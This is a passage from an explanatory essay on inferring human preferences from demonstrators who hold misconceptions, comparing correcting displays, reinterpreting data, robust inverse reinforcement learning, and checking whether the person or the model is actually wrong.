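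This corrects beliefs about the present state, but a person who knows exactly how far the lander is tilting may still be wrong about what the engine will do next. It also makes people depend on the software's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the altered display hides the evidence that could have alerted them to the error.

### Reinterpreting the data, or preparing for errors

A developer can also change how the learner interprets people's choices, without correcting the people themselves. Reddy and colleagues did this in simulation by inferring demonstrators' beliefs and using them to infer rewards. This method also works on old data from people the developer can no longer reach, but it depends on diagnosing the misconception correctly. Some false beliefs, such as confusing "up" with "down", reverse the inferred preference. If such a diagnosis is right 73% of the time, as in the spaceship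 game, a learner that treats it as certain will get the preference backwards in the other 27% of cases. It would do better to keep both possibilities open and ask another question.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't require diagnosing a misconception. The learner trains against an imaginary opponent that takes over some of its actions, so it has to find a policy that still works when some of its actions go wrong. In simulated tasks, it did better than a standard learner when the demonstrator's dynamics differed from its own. But the demonstrators understood their own environment correctly, and the learner had to act in a different one. The results may not carry over to people with misconceptions, who choose actions based on dynamics that differ from those of the world they are acting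 in.

The courier who tosses half of all parcels over a gate shows the appeal of preparing for errors, and the drawback. As before, carrying a parcel is worth 0 and a safe toss is worth 1. A courier who thinks tossing and carrying are equally good, and believes that a share $\hat p$ of tossed parcels survive, must value a broken parcel at

$$-\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

If the learner knows only that $\hat p$ is between 50% and 90%, a broken parcel could be worth anywhere from −1 to −9. At a gate where half the parcels break, a toss is worth between 0 and −4. A robot that prepares for the worst will carry every parcel, and it loses nothing by doing so even if the courier is well informed.

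However, a very cautious developer might allow for a $\hat p$ of up to 99%, so a broken parcel could be worth −99. The robot would then refuse to toss parcels even at a gate where 98% survive. If a broken parcel is really worth −9, refusing loses 0.8 points per parcel there.

The best response depends largely on what the developer knows. If people make an error only with one kind of diagram, replacing the diagram is easier than teaching them physics. Reinterpreting the data makes sense when the developer has clearly diagnosed the misconception using tasks with known goals. Teaching is more worthwhile when the same people will give feedback for months. Preparing for the worst suits high-stakes decisions where the diagnosis is uncertain, if the developer can set a sensible limit on how wrong people might be.

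### Who is mistaken?

Teaching people, changing what they see and reinterpreting their choices all assume that the person is wrong and the machine's model is right, which isn't always true. As an example of a common misconception, Naylor and colleagues mention students who think that an apple will reach the ground before a feather. The two would land together in a vacuum, but the students are right about an ordinary room, where air slows the feather much more, even if they give the wrong reason. A robot trained in a simulation without air would learn false dynamics.

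The same confusion can arise with thermostats. Unlike an ordinary furnace, many heat pumps switch on a backup heater when the setting is far above the room temperature, so turning the dial up can warm the rooms faster. A learner that treated the owner's choices as mistakes would replace accurate knowledge of that house with a general rule that doesn't hold there.

When a person and a machine disagree, which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how reliable each is in that situation. Suppose people are wrong about some kind of event 30% of the time and the machine's model is wrong 5% of the time, independently. If exactly one of them is right, there is an 11% chance that the machine is wrong. If unfamiliar conditions raise the model's error rate to 40%, that chance becomes 61%.

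Expert opinion may not settle the matter. Hestenes and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students about why things float in air or water, and only two really understood it. A test gives better evidence. For example, the developer could try ten times to start the label printer without tapping it. The developer should use the worker's own printer, since it may have a fault that others lack. Savings and climate policy take too long to test this way, so the developer would have to rely on past records or on a calculation that the person can check.

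Evidence about people in general isn't enough to override one person. About a third of the Americans surveyed by Pritoni and colleagues agreed with the valve theory, so a learner that reinterpreted everybody's dial settings would misread the other two thirds. Before setting aside what somebody says they believe, a developer needs evidence that the belief is false in that person's circumstances, and more than one sign that it affected the choice. It also helps to show the person this evidence and ask again, because they may know something the model leaves out. The printer worker, for example, may have learned that a tap settles a loose paper tray.
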